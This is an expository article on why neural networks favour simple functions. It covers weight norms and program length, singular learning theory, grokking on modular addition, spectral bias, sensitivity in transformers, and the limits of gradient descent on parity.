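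In a more everyday case, a network has to copy the 32-bit number it receives, and the training data contain only odd numbers, whose last bit is always 1. The shortest program applies the same copying instruction to every bit, so it would handle even numbers too. But in a fully connected network, where every unit receives signals from all the units in the layer before, each output has its own incoming weights, so the network has to learn each position separately. Learning to copy the other 31 bits does little to teach it to copy the last, and always outputting 1 there fits the training data perfectly.

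Conversely, some rules that take a long program to state are no harder for a network to learn. Marty and colleagues' networks received each image as a plain list of pixel values. If the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same random way, people would no longer recognise the digits, and a program might need up to about 8,800 extra bits to specify how the 1,024 pixel positions were scrambled. A fully connected network would learn the scrambled digits exactly as fast as the originals, because neither its wiring nor its random initial weights depend on which pixels are neighbours.

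Other architectures make different rules simple. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every place in an image, so it does not have to relearn a pattern for each position, and scrambling the pixels would worsen its performance. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so it can loop. A rule is simpler for a network when it needs fewer and smaller weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links this measure of simplicity to program length, but for most networks in use the two can differ widely.

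## Simplicity measured in the weights

A network can compute the same function with large weights or small ones. A simple example is a network with one input *x*, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies *x* by a weight *u*, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called a *ReLU*. The output is that number times a second weight *v*. As long as *u* is positive, the output depends on the weights only through their product *uv*. Weights of 1 and 4 give the same function as weights of 2 and 2, but the squares of the weights add up to 17 in the first case and 8 in the second.

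The *weight norm* is usually the square root of that sum. *Weight decay* adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared norm, so training shrinks any weight that does too little to reduce the loss. It would push the weights of 1 and 4 towards 2 and 2 without changing the network's answers. We can then measure a function's complexity by the smallest norm of any weights that compute it.

A cruder measure is the number of non-zero weights. To compute exclusive-or, a network can feed the sum of its two inputs to two ReLU units. One outputs the sum, and the other outputs the sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The network then subtracts twice the second output from the first, which gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2. This takes seven non-zero numbers: four input weights, one threshold and two output weights. The single unit that computes majority needs only four: three weights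 and a threshold. Majority is simpler by this count, although exclusive-or has the shorter formula and people usually learn it faster.

### How many weight settings give the same function

A computer stores weights with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of weight settings. *My impression of singular learning theory* uses this discrete picture, in which each setting produces one function and many settings can produce the same one. The more settings produce a function, the more likely it is to come up when the weights are random. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this likelihood by drawing 100 million random networks.

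*Flatness* is how far the weights can move from a particular setting before the loss rises noticeably. In the network with two weights, a small change in *u* changes the output in proportion to *v*, and vice versa. Noise in the weights therefore disturbs the output more when they are 1 and 4 than when they are 2 and 2. The setting with the smallest norm is also the flattest here, though this need not hold in larger networks.

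*Singular learning theory* makes a related idea exact. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with one of its main proponents, introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. Near a weight setting with the lowest possible loss, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ as ε shrinks.

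If the loss is *w*² for a single weight *w*, the weight has to stay within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², the good settings fill a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is *w*⁴, λ is only 1/4. If we then require a loss 10,000 times lower, the volume of good settings falls by a factor of 100 in the first case, 10,000 in the second and 10 in the third. The lower λ is, the less extra precision the weights need to reduce the loss further.

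A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all weight settings and updates them on the data. With *n* training examples, the theory predicts that the learner will favour the region where *n* × loss + λ × ln *n* is smallest, ignoring minor terms. If two regions have equal loss but coefficients λ of 1/2 and 1, then after 10,000 examples the learner gives the first about 100 times as much probability as the second, all else equal.

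### Small weights and short programs

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves that the smallest possible weight norm of a looped transformer follows the length of the shortest program. These networks apply the same layer repeatedly, gain one more place in memory at each step, and can run any program. Their weights have constant precision, meaning each is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

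To state the theorem, we raise the size of every weight to some power *p*, at least 1, and add up the results. With *p* = 2, this is the squared norm. Let *S* be the smallest such sum for any looped transformer that computes a given function, and let *K* be the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program. Then

*S* / δᵖ ≈ *K* / log₂ *K*

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K* grows without limit.

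One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so a network with sum *S* has at most *N* = *S*/δᵖ of them. The conversion removes units with no non-zero incoming weights, which do nothing, and this leaves at most about *N* units. The program then lists the remaining weights, using about log₂ *N* bits for each weight's position and a roughly constant number of bits for its value. The instructions for simulating a transformer add a fixed length. The program therefore has about *N* log₂ *N* bits, so a function whose shortest program has *K* bits needs at least about *K* / log₂ *K* non-zero weights.

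The other half turns a program into a network. It stores the program in the positions of non-zero weights within a large grid of otherwise zero weights. Every non-zero weight has the value δ, but there are so many ways to choose the positions that each one can encode close to log₂ *K* bits. A small set of additional weights steps through the grid cell by cell to recover the program, and another fixed set runs it. Both sets become negligible in size compared with the stored program as *K* grows.

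The two sides approach each other very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the proof's recipe uses about 375,000 non-zero weights in the grid, more than seven times the roughly 50,000 the formula gives. Even for a program of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store, the recipe would use 36 per cent more than the formula gives. Because the theorem describes only this limit, designers cannot use it to determine which of two particular functions needs smaller weights.

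The theorem concerns the best possible weights, and Musat does not claim that training finds them. Even the best weights give near-optimal compression only if the strength of weight decay suits the complexity of the task. The result also does not extend easily from the smallest weights to the whole range of random weights. In the *universal prior*, the starting point of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, each function's probability halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. Musat thinks random weights in looped networks are unlikely to reproduce this prior.

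When the weights of a large network are drawn independently, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm approaches zero if the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as the network grows. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network drawn ever produces any output. The first kind of distribution might still favour simple functions for some other reason, but this remains an open question. Mingard and colleagues did find a strong bias towards simple functions in networks with random weights, but those networks had no loops.

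### Small weights and small circuits

Most networks in use have a fixed number of layers, so it makes more sense to compare their weights with the size of a *circuit*, a set of "and", "or" and "not" gates wired together without loops. A circuit can reuse an intermediate result, which a formula can't do. Like a feed-forward network, it has to write out each repetition of a program's loop separately. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, compares circuit size with the weights of *residual networks*, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output.

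Jacot asks how many gates it takes to approximate a function to within an error ε. For hard functions, this number grows quickly as ε shrinks. If it grows faster than 1/ε², the average of any number of such functions needs a circuit no larger than the individual functions do, up to a constant factor. Jacot proves this by approximating the average through sampling, using many small, rough circuits and a few large, accurate ones. This property, a form of *convexity*, is useful because downhill search cannot get stuck in a convex problem. Jacot hopes to show that gradient descent finds small circuits for this reason, but has not proved it.

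Unlike the ordinary norm, the measure of the weights in its simplest form multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the outputs respond to that weight, and adds up the results. If the total is *R*, a rough calculation suggests that one could delete all but about *R*²/ε² connections while changing the outputs by only ε. With *R* = 10 and ε = 0.1, that leaves 10,000 connections, however many the network had originally. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated version of the measure.

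The resulting theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the measure in terms of circuit size, but the bounds are loose. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. Minimising the measure therefore guarantees only a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest circuit's size, so a task that needs 1,000 gates might end up with a million. The bounds also depend on smoothness. A tiny circuit can compute a function that jumps abruptly from 0 to 1 at some threshold, but a network needs large weights to produce such a steep rise.

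### Addition on a circle

*Modular addition* shows how much the simplest method for a network can differ from the one a person would choose. It works like adding hours on a clock, which in the standard experiment has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. A person would write the rule in one line: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 100 plus 50 gives 37.

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out how it computed the answers. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. Its first layer is a table with a row of adjustable numbers for each symbol. After training, the rows placed the 113 symbols around circles.

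The method is easier to follow on a clock with 7 hours. To add 5 and 4, the network goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the position of each number on the circle. Each hour is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The table stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
2. It combines these numbers to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. School trigonometry gives the rules: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are −0.22 and 0.97, which is the position of 2. Going past a full turn has taken care of the subtraction.
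3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, the cosine of the angle between the total and *c*. The score is 1 if *c* is right and lower otherwise.
4. It repeats all this on circles where each hour covers a larger angle, and adds up the scores. At frequency 2, for example, each hour is twice 51.4 degrees.

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
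| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding the second circle increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because different wrong answers score close to the correct one on different circles. With 113 hours, the best wrong answer on a single circle would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

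Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the network's other components were apparently adding only noise.

Representing numbers as points on circles would not shorten a program, but it works with small weights. The first layer stores a row for every symbol anyway, so storing cosines is no harder than storing other values. The person's rule ends with a single number between 0 and 112, which the output layer must turn into 113 separate scores. For the correct answer to always score at least one point more than its neighbours, the output weights on that number must rise by at least 2 from each answer to the next, so they span a range of at least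 224. With the circles, weights between −1 and 1 give a lead of more than two points. This comparison does not prove that the circles have the smallest possible norm, but it shows why a rule that is short in words can require large weights.

### Why weight decay favours the circles

Before the network found this method, it memorised the training pairs, reaching perfect accuracy on them while doing badly on the others. It started to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed generalisation known as *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, as the sum of squared weights fell. The sudden improvement came when the network shed what it had memorised and the sum fell more sharply. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok.

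*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the change by comparing the efficiency of "circuits", its term for any mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into scores. Once the network gets all the training answers right, larger scores still reduce the loss because they express more confidence, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can reduce the loss further by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

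The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store every new pair. The circles already give the right answer for new pairs, so their efficiency stays the same. So there should be a critical training set size below which memorising is more efficient and above which the circles are. This trade-off resembles the one in description length.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that the networks needed a larger weight norm to produce scores of a given size when there were more examples. In networks that relied on the circles, the norm needed did not depend on the size of the training set. The theory also predicted a reversal nobody had reported, which they call *ungrokking*. They continued training networks that had learned the task perfectly from all the pairs, but used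 only a small subset of the pairs. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. The theory also correctly predicted that this threshold would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

Near the critical size, neither circuit should have much of an advantage. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at middling accuracy. The researchers had expected such cases to be rare, because efficiency varied a good deal with the random initial weights.

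Ungrokking is strong evidence that efficiency matters, because the networks already had the general solution and lost it when they had less data to fit. But efficiency does not explain why memorising comes first, and Varma and colleagues leave that question open. They call their account incomplete because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and they suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay in those cases.

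### Other ways to do the same sum

Later work found that networks do not all add in the same way. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues identified two methods in 2023, named "Clock" and "Pizza", that both give correct answers. Clock is the method described above, which multiplies cosines and sines. Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and uses its direction from the centre. If the numbers are on opposite sides, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so the network needs other circles to handle those pairs.

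A network's architecture influences which method it learns. Transformers use *attention*, which weights parts of the input according to their content. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports earlier findings that models without attention can solve the task without the trigonometric identities. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives a solution by hand for an even simpler network, again using waves that reinforce one another at the correct answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm covers the networks' solutions. If so, Clock and Pizza would be variants of that algorithm, though they would still have different requirements for the weights.

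### Whether a function can be simple in itself

Clock and Pizza compute the same function, so no measure defined on functions alone can distinguish them. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman describes deep learning as a search for programs and concludes that simplicity makes no sense apart from implementation. On this view, a function is simple if some short program computes it. But gradient descent uses only the current weights and the directions in which it can change them, so it does not compare all programs. Two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same loss but may respond differently to further training.

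The network with two weights computes the same function whether its weights are 1 and 4 or 2 and 2. But if the labels change slightly, one small step of gradient descent changes the output about twice as much when the weights are 1 and 4 as when they are 2 and 2 (a ratio of 17 to 8).

Furman is right that training depends on the implementation, but a function can still have a simplicity of its own. Kolmogorov complexity and the smallest weight norm are both minimums over all implementations of a function, so each gives the function a definite number once the machine or architecture is fixed. Training may never reach the implementation with the minimum, so the number doesn't necessarily predict what a network learns. Designers ultimately care about the function, since it determines how the network will answer new questions.

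*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) also criticises the theory on this point. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner favours settings with a low learning coefficient, but it does not show that those settings compute functions anyone would call simple. The paper gives the example of a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials, arranged so that, according to the theory, it favours a polynomial that looks less plausible than another.

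An example with a single weight shows how the choice of formula can change λ. Suppose a learner has to find a coefficient whose true value is 7. If the coefficient is the weight *w*, the loss near the solution is (*w* − 7)² and λ is 1/2. If the learner instead computes the coefficient as 7 + *w*³, the loss is *w*⁶ and λ is 1/6. A much larger range of weights now gives a coefficient close to 7, though 7 itself is no simpler. Building 7 into the formula has the same effect as building a one-bit program for a favoured rule into a universal machine.

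In the discussion of *My criticism of singular learning theory*, a defender of the theory accepted that such learners are possible and separated two questions. The defender thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all. It does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, but it narrows that question to why networks trained on natural data have low learning coefficients. Skalse agreed that this is real progress and that low coefficients probably go with simplicity in neural networks. The two disagree mainly about what to study next, and Skalse would rather study directly which functions the weights produce.

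The theory's predictions are exact only in the limit of infinite data, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with realistic amounts of data, the errors could be enormous in networks with many weights. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian updating. One participant in the discussion with Skalse argued that this difference is needed to explain why networks sometimes keep memorising modular addition when a general solution is available.

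Skalse's own proposal has two premises. The first is that an explanation of why networks generalise must show that their inductive bias matches people's expectations about a problem, since people judge which generalisations are good. The second is that computational complexity captures most of those expectations. If both are true, the explanation has to connect the weights with computational complexity. Skalse expected fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits. Jacot later proved a theorem that is a step towards such a connection for residual networks, though the connection it establishes is loose.

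The premise about human expectations is less secure. Even on the six classic categories, formula length only roughly matched how difficult people found each one, and counting gates leaves out the everyday concepts that people rely on. So a network could favour small circuits and still generalise in ways that surprise its designers.

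## Smooth functions first: spectral bias and low sensitivity

Abrupt jumps require large weights, so pressure towards small weights also favours functions that change gradually. We can measure this smoothness from a function's outputs alone. It predicts much of what networks learn early in training and some of what they end up learning. But people would rank the simplicity of some functions very differently from a ranking by smoothness.

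### Frequency and degree

Any reasonably well-behaved function of one real input *z* between 0 and 1 is a sum of waves, each with its own coefficient. The wave sin(2π*kz*) completes *k* cycles as *z* goes from 0 to 1, and *k* is its *frequency*. For example, sin(2π*z*) + 0.1 sin(100π*z*) is a broad hill and valley (frequency 1) with a fine ripple on top (frequency 50). A function is smooth if low-frequency waves make up most of it.

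Functions on bits have a similar decomposition, the *Fourier-Walsh expansion*. It codes each bit as +1 or −1 and writes the function as a weighted sum of products of bits. Each product is a parity function, because it is −1 exactly when an odd number of its bits are −1. For example, the majority of three bits *a*, *b* and *c* is ½*a* + ½*b* + ½*c* − ½*abc*. If *a* and *b* are +1 and *c* is −1, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should. The *degree* of a product is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its products. Majority therefore has degree 3. The exclusive-or of *a* and *b* has degree 2, because it is the single product *ab*, apart from its sign.

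### Why slow waves come first

The order of learning is easiest to explain in a *linearised* network, one so wide that training barely changes any single weight. The slopes, meaning how strongly the output at each input responds to each weight, then stay almost constant. Because all inputs share the same weights, correcting the output at one input also changes the output at others. The *neural tangent kernel*, *K*, measures how large this effect is between two inputs. We calculate it by multiplying their slopes weight by weight and adding up the results.

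Suppose there are two training inputs close together, with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂. *K* is 0.505 for each input with itself and 0.495 for the pair. Under gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate η, the errors change at these rates:

- *e*₁ changes at −η(0.505*e*₁ + 0.495*e*₂)
- *e*₂ changes at −η(0.495*e*₁ + 0.505*e*₂)

Adding the two lines shows that the sum of the errors shrinks at a rate of η times its current size. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the difference shrinks at 0.01η times its current size. The sum therefore takes 4.6/η units of time to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value, and the difference takes 460/η. The network learns what the two neighbours have in common 100 times faster than it learns to tell them apart.

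With more training examples, the errors split into more such patterns, called *modes*, and each shrinks independently of the others:

error in a mode at time *t* = initial error × exp(−η × λ × *t*)

Here λ is the mode's *eigenvalue*, which was 1 for the sum and 0.01 for the difference. A slowly varying error has the same sign at neighbouring inputs, so the corrections reinforce each other and λ is large. A rapidly varying error has opposite signs at neighbouring inputs, so the corrections mostly cancel and λ is small. Cao, Fang and colleagues proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) that training decomposes in this way. They also showed that, when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, wide networks learn low-degree patterns, the sphere's equivalent of slow waves, more easily than high-degree ones.

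The derivation has two limitations. The slopes of real networks change during training, sometimes a lot. Also, slow waves come first only if *K* is large for nearby inputs and small for distant ones, which depends on the architecture.

Smoothness also affects what a network does between the training points. If every training input is a multiple of 1/200, waves with frequencies 5 and 205 agree on all of them. A network that fits these points will normally produce something close to the slower wave, because the faster wave's extra swings would not reduce the loss.

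### Experiments with waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced the term *spectral bias* for this order of learning in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with 6 layers of 256 units on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten waves, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fast waves accounted for most of the initial loss. The formula above predicts this, because a mode's amplitude does not affect the rate at which its error shrinks.

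Rahaman and colleagues also moved the weights of trained networks in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the output deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts. The high-frequency parts therefore require finely adjusted weights, and the settings that produce them occupy a small volume of weight space.

In another experiment, researchers trained the network to distinguish two handwritten digits and added a wave to the target values as noise. Rapidly varying noise did little harm to the network's best performance on new images, because the network learned the digits before it fitted the noise. Slowly varying noise did significant harm because the network fitted it straight away. Spectral bias therefore protects against errors in the data only if they vary rapidly from one input to the next.

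The frequency a network has to learn also depends on how the data are laid out in the input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed the training points on a closed curve in the plane and trained networks to fit a wave that rose and fell as many as 200 times around it. The task was hard when the curve was a circle and became easier as they bent it into a flower with more petals. On the flower, a function that varies more slowly across the plane can produce the same rapid wave along the curve.

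### Sensitivity in transformers

For functions on bits, low *sensitivity* takes the place of low frequency. For transformers, researchers measure sensitivity as the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the answer. It is 1 for parity, about ½ for a random function, and 1/*n* for a function that copies one of its *n* bits. Multiplied by *n*, it equals the average degree of the products in the Fourier-Walsh expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients. For majority, all four squared coefficients are ¼, so the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, as before.

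*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 and inputs mostly of 20 bits, transformers computed functions of far lower sensitivity than LSTMs did. With the starting weights that engineers use in practice, both kinds of network computed functions of low sensitivity, and the gap was smaller.

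They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels, so there was no rule to find. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but it was much lower in the transformers once they fitted every label. On functions that depended on only a few bits, transformers labelled new inputs almost perfectly even when 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did badly on new inputs.

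*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the shape of the loss landscape. A transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum, where a small change in the weights ruins the fit.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a related result about random weights. They counted the inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Majority has very many of these, because one flip can change the answer only when the vote is nearly tied. Parity has none, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, although its average sensitivity is low. For a transformer of width *D* with *L* layers that must answer with at least a fixed confidence, random weights almost surely give at least *N* to the power (*D*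 − 1)/(2*L*) − 5 such inputs once the input length *N* is large enough. Parity and first-bit copying fall below this number, so random weights almost never compute either function at every input length. The result is not explained by how common such functions are, because a function picked at random has only about a 63 per cent chance of having even one such input.

The theorem cannot apply to short inputs. With a width of 64 and two layers, the bound is *N* to the power 10.75, which is more than the total number of inputs until *N* reaches 65. In experiments at moderate lengths, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers did learn to copy the first bit and to compute majority, but not parity.

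A bias towards low sensitivity can make a transformer learn the wrong function when the inputs are noisy. If each bit has a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, a single bit coded as ±1 keeps 80 per cent of its value on average, but a product of four bits keeps only 41 per cent (0.8 to the power 4). Noise weakens products of many bits the most, so the best guess from noisy bits tends to be a less sensitive function than the true one. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers can recover several standard functions from such data but generally fail on random functions of a few bits. LSTMs also fail on these random functions, but because they overfit.

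Networks that learn to generate data show the same weakness. In *Unlearnable phases of matter*, Kumar, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on 49-bit patterns from a model of quantum error correction. Every pattern had an even number of 1s, but the network failed to learn this constraint when the simulated error rate exceeded about 11 per cent.

### What the architecture contributes

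In the linearised network, the architecture determines the eigenvalues, which set the order in which gradient descent learns the parts of a function. To isolate the effect of the architecture, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks in *Neural Redshift*. They gave each network random weights, computed its output on a grid of points in a square and treated the result as a greyscale image. They scored the image by its average frequency, by its average degree when written as a sum of polynomials, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three scores agreed closely.

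Nearly all ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size. In networks with hyperbolic tangent or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. This fits the earlier finding by Mingard and colleagues that widely spread weights weaken the bias in hyperbolic tangent networks. Residual connections lowered complexity, and multiplying internal signals by one another raised it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread, largely removed the effect of weight size. The number of units per layer made no difference.

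As a control, Teney and colleagues built a network that gives all frequencies equal weight. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs, so gradient descent alone is evidently not enough to produce a useful bias.

They also trained networks on a task with an adjustable frequency. The inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the network had to predict whether dividing their sum by *M* left a remainder in the lower half of the possible range. With a smaller *M*, the answer flips more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the rule for *M* = 10. They could fit the training data perfectly for *M* = 7 and *M* = 4 but failed on new cases. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of the activation, with faster patterns needing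 a larger multiplier.

The multiplier also influenced which of two cues a network used. When a digit and a band of colour both predicted the target, networks with small multipliers favoured the colour. Accuracy on the digit peaked at intermediate multipliers and then fell. Reliance on the easier cue therefore depended partly on how the network was built. Starting a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function still did not lead to a complex solution, so the function a network started with did not matter.

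### Learning a different bias

If ReLU makes networks favour smooth functions, another activation function might suit other tasks better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for one automatically. They represented the activation as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out examples.

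For classifying images, the search gained almost nothing. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smoothed version very similar to one already in wide use. The gains came elsewhere:

- **Regression:** When networks had to output the class of the same images as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, learned activations were clearly more accurate.
- **Tables:** On 16 real datasets arranged in rows and columns, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned activations closed the gap, partly by producing sharp steps like those of a tree.
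- **Shortcuts:** Each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and both predicted the label. ReLU networks ignored the photograph, scoring no better than the 10 per cent expected by chance when only the photograph was informative. A learned activation shifted them towards the photograph, although with enough training they returned mainly to the digit.
- **Modular addition:** Networks learned to add on a clock with 27 hours about ten times faster, with almost no grokking.

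Teney and colleagues also compared activations across 22 algorithmic tasks, scoring each activation by how close it came to the best speed or accuracy on the task. ReLU averaged 19.9 per cent, and a single activation learned on all 22 tasks averaged 61.5 per cent.

These results show that better biases than ReLU's exist for many tasks. They are weaker evidence that complexity explains the improvement, because the search maximised accuracy and the researchers measured complexity afterwards. In the regression tasks, more complex networks were more accurate. But on photographs of house numbers, networks with equal complexity differed in accuracy, so the learned activations must also have changed something the complexity measure misses.

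### A checkerboard and a smooth surface

A checkerboard with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a very short rule: a square is black if its row and column numbers add up to an even number. A person who has seen one corner can continue the pattern. But the colours go through 500 cycles along each side. Suppose we train a network on 10,000 labelled positions, each given as two numbers between 0 and 1. These cover at most one square in a hundred, and smoothness doesn't help the network predict the others, because squares that share an edge always have opposite colours.

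A surface's height could be the sum of 2,500 slow waves, each with an arbitrary coefficient and at most 25 cycles along a side. If each coefficient takes 10 bits, describing the surface takes 25,000 bits, and for nearly all choices of coefficients no program is much shorter. Nobody could put the rule into words. But 10,000 evenly spaced examples provide about four per cycle of the fastest waves in each direction, and the height at one point is a good guide to the height nearby. A network with a bias towards smooth functions should do well on the surface and fail on the checkerboard.

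Among functions on bits, too, the one with the shorter description can have the higher sensitivity. Parity of 40 bits has a one-line program and the highest possible sensitivity. A random function of 10 of those bits takes about 1,050 bits to describe (1,024 answers, plus the choice of bits), but its sensitivity is only about one eighth of parity's. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, while the reverse need not hold. Complexity here is low relative to the full list of answers, which has over a trillion entries for 40 bits, so a low-complexity function can still have a description far too long for a person to state.

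*Neural Redshift* reports close agreement between frequency and compression in the functions that networks with random weights compute. Such networks hardly ever produce a large checkerboard, so this agreement is consistent with the cases above.

The checkerboard's difficulty also depends on the encoding. If the network receives the row and column numbers in binary, 10 bits each, the colour is the exclusive-or of the last bit of each number. This function depends on only two of the 20 input bits, with degree 2 and a sensitivity of one tenth. A function's smoothness therefore depends on how the input is encoded, just as a formula's length depends on the list of features it can use.

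### Degree along a line

A polynomial's degree is another measure of smoothness. A straight line has degree 1, and a curve with more bends needs a higher degree. Fitting a polynomial to a network with thousands of inputs is impractical because there would be too many terms. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* avoids this by gradually blending one training example into another, recording the network's outputs during the blend, and fitting a polynomial in a single variable to those outputs. The *effective degree* is the average of the degrees of the terms, weighted by the sizes of their coefficients. A fit with a coefficient of 0.9 at degree 1 and 0.1 at degree 5 has an effective degree of 1.4, although its ordinary degree is 5. The study also uses a version that does not divide by the total size of the coefficients. It averages the results over many pairs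 of examples.

The study trained an image classifier with 27 combinations of training settings. Effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the *generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy, so networks with smoother functions tended to lose less accuracy on new images. The weight norm correlated in the wrong direction, with larger norms going with smaller gaps. On modular division, effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where it began to generalise, and then fell. The weight norm kept growing, whereas Nanda and colleagues had seen it fall during modular addition. A network can evidently learn a smoother function without its weights shrinking overall.

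Effective degree is differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can penalise it directly. Adding this penalty raised the accuracy of a small transformer on a standard set of photographs from 87.8 to 90.8 per cent. On the much larger ImageNet, the gain was between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. The penalty favours simpler functions, whereas the learned activations often helped by allowing more complex ones. These findings are compatible because the learned activations brought little benefit in image classification, where the penalty helped. The study also found that the penalty can fail when the simpler feature is easier to exploit but less reliable under changed conditions.

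## What gradient descent can find

Some functions have no slowly varying part for a network to learn first. One example is parity on many bits, where any guess that uses only some of those bits is right half the time. A network of modest size can represent parity, but gradient descent may never find it.

A function is *easier to learn* when gradient descent needs fewer examples, training steps and hidden units to find it. Kolmogorov complexity and the smallest weight norm describe only the function itself, but ease of learning also depends on the path the weights take during training. Most training uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates the slopes at each step from a small random batch of examples.

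### A secret subset of 30 bits

Suppose someone secretly chooses some of 30 input bits and labels each input by whether an odd number of the chosen bits are 1. We can describe the choice in 30 bits, each recording whether the input bit at that position was chosen.

A few dozen examples are enough to recover it. With only three bits, let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ be 1 for the chosen positions and 0 for the others. Each example then gives an equation:

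- Input 110 has label 1, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ is odd.
- Input 011 has label 1, so *s*₂ + *s*₃ is odd.
- Input 111 has label 0, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ is even.

The first and third equations imply that *s*₃ is 1. The second then implies that *s*₂ is 0, and the first that *s*₁ is 1. *Gaussian elimination* does the same for any number of bits. With 30 bits and 40 random examples, about 999 times in 1,000 only one subset fits all the examples, and a computer finds it almost instantly. The method relies on every label being correct.

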